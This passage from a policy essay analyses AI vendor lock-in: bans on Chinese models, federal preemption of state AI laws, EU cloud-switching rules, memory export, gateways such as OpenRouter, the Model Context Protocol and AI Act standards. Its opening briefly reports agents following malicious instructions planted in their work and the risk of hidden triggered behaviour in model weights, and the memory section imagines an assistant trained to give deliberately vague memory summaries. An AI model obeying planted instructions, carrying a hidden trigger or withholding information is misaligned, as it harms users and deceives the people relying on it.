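In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, and the weakness does not show that anyone in China intended it. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch the model off. The remaining danger is in the weights themselves, where tests can find ordinary faults but might miss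 behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal.

The weakest premise is that removal would take years. In Kim's study of retired models, most applications needed only a few lines of new code, although they usually stayed with the same vendor. The Defense Department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from national security work. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and a move in the other direction would probably take similar work. Removal could take much longer for a company that has trained its own product on top of a Chinese model. The chairs' warning may therefore be right about only a minority of companies.

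American vendors would gain from a ban. At OpenRouter's average prices in mid-2025, a contractor forced by a ban to switch from open models to closed ones would have paid $186,000 a year for 100 billion tokens instead of $23,000. The plan to build up American open models would reduce this effect, since any hosting company could offer them. A proposal written only to benefit closed-model vendors would probably have left out that plan.

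A consistent version of the rule would also cover dependence on American suppliers, which can refuse a customer's terms or retire a model. The government could require contractors to show that they can replace any model used in sensitive work, from any country, within a fixed period. That would address the fear of slow removal more directly than a ban, but it would not protect against a hidden fault before the model is replaced. To choose between the two, Congress needs records of how long companies have taken to remove Chinese models, and tests comparing current Chinese and American models on the same jobs.

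### One federal rule in place of state laws

Many AI companies want Congress to set one national rule and stop states from adding their own, which lawyers call preemption. They argue that differing state laws, revised every year, force them to keep changing their products and paperwork, and that a single rule would let them plan.

Congress has not settled whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop from a budget bill a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which included no federal safety rule in return. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In November 2026, Amodei described preemption as still "hotly debated". According to Parekh, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so a different majority will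 decide what happens next.

For now, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises from the companies. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If Congress blocked state safety laws without passing one of its own, the rules would be stable only in the sense that companies could keep following their own promises.

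Complying with different state laws is a real expense, and it burdens small companies most. If compliance cost $250,000 in each of twenty states, a company would pay $5 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a vendor that takes in $10 billion, and half for a startup that takes in $10 million. Small companies therefore have more reason to complain, though laws aimed at the most capable models often spare them. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under a single national law, the largest vendors would have only one legislature to persuade, which would be worth more to them than the savings on compliance.

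The weakest premise is that no safer change is available. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as Amodei proposes. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the law. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits than a single national ceiling would, so they are not what Stigler would have expected from a company seeking protection. Anthropic might still do better under strict rules than competitors that have spent less on safety. Mowshowitz would accept broader preemption for ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes, but not for the most advanced models.

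A federal minimum would not solve the problem for a company that faces contradictory state laws. If one state required it to keep records of conversations and another required it to delete them, it could not obey both by choosing the stricter rule. Another objection is democratic. A company that builds one product for the whole country may follow California's rules everywhere, though Texans have no vote in California. But letting states try different rules first tests those rules. If one state's incident reports prevent accidents, Congress can copy them, and if they only produce paperwork, the mistake has affected one state. A faulty national ceiling would bind everyone until Congress changed it.

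Supporters of preemption could strengthen their case by publishing what companies spend to comply with state AI laws and separating the cost of contradictory requirements from the cost of stricter ones. Contradictions are a good reason for Congress to override particular state rules. If most of the money goes to meeting stricter safety requirements, the companies would also have to show that those requirements cost more than the harm they prevent. The companies could show that they apply the stability argument consistently by accepting a federal rule that gives their customers the same predictability, such as a minimum time that a model must remain available after the vendor announces its retirement.

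## Whether notice, portability and open standards shift the gains

Longer notice before a model is retired is unlikely to disrupt anyone, because the old model keeps running in the meantime. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for models in general release, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, according to Kim. Anthropic promises 60 days. It has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but buyers cannot send requests to stored weights.

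Short notice can help a vendor keep its customers. When the vendor retires its current model, the imaginary insurer would come out $40,000 ahead by moving to the rival instead of the vendor's next model, but moving to the rival takes more work. If that work takes five months and the vendor gives two months' notice, the insurer will probably have to accept the vendor's next model.

Among the programmers in Kim who named their new model, 13% of those who moved before the shutdown changed vendor, compared with 7% of those who moved after it. This is only weak evidence that moving early makes people more likely to change vendor, because Kim treats the two rates as the same and people who plan ahead may differ in other ways too.

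If running an old model costs $10 million a year, four more months of notice would cost the vendor about $3.3 million, and buyers would probably pay some of that through higher prices. Better warnings would cost much less. Vendors usually email the account holder, but that person may be a contractor who left long ago, and some programmers learned of a retirement only from an error message. Kim suggests putting the warning in the model's responses, where the running software can detect it.

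### The EU's rules on leaving a cloud supplier

Notice helps only when a vendor withdraws something, but the EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave when they choose. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a vendor may not require more than two months' notice before a switch begins. It then has 30 days to complete its part, and must keep the service running, give reasonable help and protect the data during that time. If 30 days is technically impossible, the vendor must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, and has at least another 30 days afterwards to retrieve data.

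These rules address the fear of disruption fairly well, because nobody has to switch and those who do can keep the old service until the new one is ready. TSB's customers had no period when both services were available.

Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge customers for switching, but only enough to cover the supplier's own costs. After that date, they may not charge for switching at all. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers can still face ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between suppliers they use in parallel, and their own migration costs.

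For many AI buyers, their own costs are by far the largest part of the cost of switching. Suppose the insurer stores a million claims, each with twenty 3-megabyte photographs, for a total of 60 terabytes. At $80 a terabyte, taking the data out would cost $4,800. The ban would save the insurer that amount, but it would still have $250,000 in other switching costs. A company with a video archive a hundred times as large would save $480,000.

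A penalty for ending a contract early could easily outweigh the saving. If the insurer had a year left at $200,000 and the penalty were half of that, leaving would cost $100,000. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data.

Proposed amendments would expressly allow such penalties if they are proportionate. The amendments would also exempt two kinds of contract made on or before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties: those for services that the supplier has largely adapted to one customer, and those of small and medium-sized suppliers. Neither exemption would cover basic infrastructure, and the rules on switching charges would still apply to both kinds of contract.

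These changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations in the European Parliament paused because of divisions within its largest group.

### Which AI services the rules cover

The Data Act's switching rules cover services that give customers on-demand computing resources they can configure and scale. The Act does not treat AI as a separate category. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, counts around 17 elements in the definition of a covered service, many of them open to interpretation. The table follows Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci's reading in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*.

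| AI service | Do the switching rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Model that a business pays for by the token | Probably |
| Models hosted on a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | Yes |
| Consumer chatbot | Probably not |
| Business chatbot with administrator controls | More likely the more a customer can configure |
| System built for one client | Possibly exempt from some duties |

A consumer chatbot resembles music streaming, which the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4* (2026) excludes from the rules because the customer is paying for music, not computing. But that guidance is not binding, so the courts may decide differently.

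Where the rules apply, the insurer could take its prompts and stored documents but would have no right under the Act to the model's weights. If it had paid for fine-tuning, it could probably recover the examples it supplied but not the fine-tuned model. Suppliers of basic infrastructure must also help customers get equivalent results from a new supplier. Suppliers of other services, which probably include most AI models, only have to provide open interfaces, follow any official compatibility standards and export the data in a usable format. Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025) adds that the old supplier does not have to help rebuild the service at the new one. The customer would still pay for rewriting and testing.

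### Why British cloud customers rarely switch

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch suppliers each year, according to the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Suppliers charge customers egress fees for taking data out, which most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Suppliers' features and interfaces also differ, and staff who know one cloud often lack the skills for another. Many customers think switching isn't worthwhile.

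Amazon and Microsoft each have 30% to 40% of the infrastructure market, and for years both have earned returns well above their cost of capital. These returns are some of the better evidence that suppliers can keep the gain from switching costs. But the CMA also blames high entry costs and Microsoft's software licences, so switching costs do not explain all of the profit. As an illustration, the CMA calculates that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

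The CMA objected to only some of the practices that tie customers in. It found that rivals can profitably compete against discounts for committed spending, and that free credits for new customers were not harming competition but could if they grew. Both findings fit the view that vendors give customers some of the later profit to win a sale.

In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also promised direct connections between their data centres. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) says it is not yet clear whether these changes give customers more choice. It found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, which makes some Microsoft software more expensive to run on rival clouds. Because so few customers leave, Amazon and Microsoft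 probably lost little income by dropping the fees for those who do, while changing the licences could have cost Microsoft much more.

The promises are voluntary. Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that such commitments are hard to enforce. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) says AI services now give customers "unprecedented freedom to choose". But in October the CMA concluded that more could be done, and in November it began gathering evidence on two tools that developers use to control access and run applications, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft's business software "strategic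 market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on it.

### Moving an assistant's memory

Someone who switches AI assistants usually has little data to move and no egress fee to pay. ChatGPT users can download their conversations and copy their custom instructions, which are ordinary text. Anthropic provides a prompt for getting another assistant to write out its stored memories, which the user then pastes into Claude. The same method works for moving memories from Claude to another assistant.

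The copy may be incomplete because the old assistant selects what to list and can leave out details it would have looked up in past conversations. Users also have to set up connections to email or calendars again. A new model may use the same memory differently, as the tests with a stored preference for short answers showed. Files also don't contain a model's manner, as GPT-4o's users found.

European data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. Regulators have interpreted this to include records of what people did, but not conclusions a company drew from those records. A user can therefore demand the messages in which they mentioned a bad back, but perhaps not the assistant's note that they are likely to avoid long flights.

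In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a company gains power when it can recall a shared history much better than its customer can. They imagine a customer disputing a refused loan while the company cites old conversations that the customer has no record of. Exporting those conversations would help the customer even if they never switched companies. Dorri and Zwick expect rights to portability and deletion to reduce the harm, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure it.

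Users gain most from memory export, which costs vendors little to provide. It also creates a privacy risk, since anyone who gets into an account can download years of conversations at once. Vendors have more reason to help people bring memories in than take them out. If a rival's import tool works by prompting the user's current assistant for its memories, the current vendor could train that assistant to give only a vague summary. A right to a complete file would therefore be more dependable than a prompt.

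### Gateways and the sale of OpenRouter

A business that expects to change models can send its requests through a gateway, which translates them into the format each vendor uses. The insurer would have one connection, one bill and perhaps a backup model in case the first fails.

Few of the programmers in Kim's study had prepared in this way. Only 3% of the moves were in code that already used a gateway or similar layer, and 70% of those came after the shutdown, about the same share as in code without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median move added 20 lines in code with a layer and eight in code without one, probably because simple applications seldom have a gateway. Adding a layer during the move took 164 lines.

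A gateway can become a default too. A company may rely on the gateway's spending limits, records and rules for choosing models, which may not work with another gateway. If the gateway picks the model automatically, it also determines which vendor gets the sale, much as a browser's default determines which search engine gets the query.

OpenRouter (2026), the largest gateway, announced on 19 August that it was joining the payments company Stripe and expected to complete the deal within weeks. It said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models. Neither the announcement nor the companies' own accounts gave a price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) reported more than $7 billion, and Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, reported $8 billion. A few months earlier, investors had valued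 OpenRouter at $1.3 billion.

If customers pay an average of 50 cents per million tokens and the gateway keeps 5%, it would collect about $91 million a year at 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, $8 billion would equal about 88 years of fees. Growth could justify the price, since OpenRouter says its volume has risen at least tenfold every year. Another explanation, from Albergotti, is that Stripe can accept thin margins on each request because it wants the relationship with the customer.

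OpenRouter promises that Stripe's ownership will not affect how it routes requests, and says it wants a market where "no single model becomes the default by inertia". Customers could check the routing promise if OpenRouter published its routing rules and any payments from vendors. They could also keep a direct connection to one vendor so that they could leave the gateway quickly.

### The Model Context Protocol

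Gateways connect a business to models, and the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data. The insurer could put its claims database behind a small program, called a server, that lists the operations it supports, such as finding a policy by number. The application running the model gives it this list. To look up a policy, the model writes a request, the application passes the request to the server, and the server returns the record. Another vendor's model can use the same server.

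Connecting five AI applications to twenty tools could take 100 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 25 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support the protocol just once. Buyers and small toolmakers gain most, because a new tool can work with every major assistant from the start. Vendors gain too, but they can no longer lock customers in through connectors alone.

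Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and its main competitors adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Member companies fund the Agentic AI Foundation, while the protocol's maintainers decide technical changes. This arrangement makes it difficult for Anthropic to start charging for the protocol or to change it in ways that suit only Claude.

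Vendors can still lock buyers in by adding their own extensions to an open standard. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, compares AI with databases. SQL, the standard query language, worked with any supplier's database, but Oracle's extension, PL/SQL, did not. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and would have had to rewrite them to leave Oracle. Messer is an entrepreneur who promotes his own networks as a better kind of dependence, but his warning about extensions is sound. Buyers can limit the risk by keeping their own rules in the part of the standard that every vendor supports.

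The protocol could also become hard to fix. Its first version had no standard way to check whether a server should trust a request. A revision in March 2025 added one, when few companies depended on the protocol. Once thousands of servers run an old version, an application that drops support for that version loses access to their tools, much as a telephone operator that abandoned SS7 would lose calls. Regular retirement dates for old versions would help if the maintainers set them before most users have built on the protocol.

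### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act

A standard tied to a law is harder to ignore than the protocol, which its users chose to adopt. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If the European Commission approves a standard, regulators presume that a vendor following it complies with the duties it covers. A vendor may comply in another way, but then has to prove that its method is good enough.

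The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. National standards bodies send experts to their joint AI committee, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. If an expert costs $200,000 a year and spends a fifth of their time on the committee for three years, the employer pays $120,000 for the committee work. That is a trivial expense for Microsoft, but a small charity might not be able to afford it.

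Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in January 2025 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. It argues that large technology firms are shaping the rules that will bind them. The usual reply is that the committee needs people who have built and tested such systems, most of whom work for companies. National bodies also consult the public and vote on the drafts, and the Commission can refuse to approve the result.

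Both sides have a point. Comparing early drafts and companies' comments with the final text would help show who got their way, which a count of seats does not. If companies' requests repeatedly weakened a test without a technical reason, the charge of capture would be much stronger. Paying independent experts and civil society groups to attend would reduce the companies' advantage without losing their expertise.

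The standards are also late. EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes* (2026) reports that the Commission cited unfinished standards when it proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Lawmakers adopted the package of AI amendments on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A delay gives vendors more time to comply, whether or not their experts slowed the work on standards, and makes job applicants wait longer for protection.

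Standards bodies normally review a published standard within five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, and a revision can take several more. The Commission can act sooner by withdrawing its approval or, in some cases, by writing its own specifications. But vendors that have built their testing around the old text can then make their own case for stability. A standard that sets a required result, such as a maximum error rate, should stay useful longer than one that prescribes a particular testing tool.

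### Who pays for each measure

| Measure | Who pays first | Who gains most | What could become hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Vendor | Buyers with slow testing or approval | Little, if the notice has an end date |
| No exit charges | Supplier losing the customer | Customers with a lot of stored data | Little |
| Memory export | Vendor | Users with a long history | The export format |
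| Gateway | Buyer, through fees | Buyers who change models often | The gateway |
| Shared protocol | Companies that support it | Buyers and small toolmakers | The protocol |
| Technical standard | Vendors, and experts' employers | Vendors that already comply, and the public if the tests are good | The required tests |

Measures that cut switching costs can help buyers who never switch. Suppose a gateway and a shared protocol save the insurer $40,000 of the $100,000 it would spend rewriting prompts and connections. Switching would then cost $210,000 and still save only $180,000, so the insurer would stay. But its vendor could raise the bill by only $30,000 over three years, instead of $70,000, before leaving became worthwhile. When toll-free numbers became portable, large American businesses similarly got lower prices, many of them without leaving AT&T.

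Longer notice adds to this effect. When the vendor retires a model, moving to the rival would now cost the insurer $100,000 more than taking the vendor's next model, down from $140,000, so leaving would put the insurer $80,000 ahead. It can collect that gain, or bargain with it, only if it has time to finish testing the rival's model. New buyers may lose part of their first-year discount, because a vendor will pay less to win a customer who can leave.

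Notice and free exits carry the least risk of disruption because they leave the existing service in place and let each customer decide. Regulators could start with these rights and explicitly extend them to AI services sold to businesses. Common standards need more caution, since a mistake in one affects everyone who follows it. Burnat and Davidson's model suggests that easier switching is a weak substitute for an independent audit when the goal is safety.
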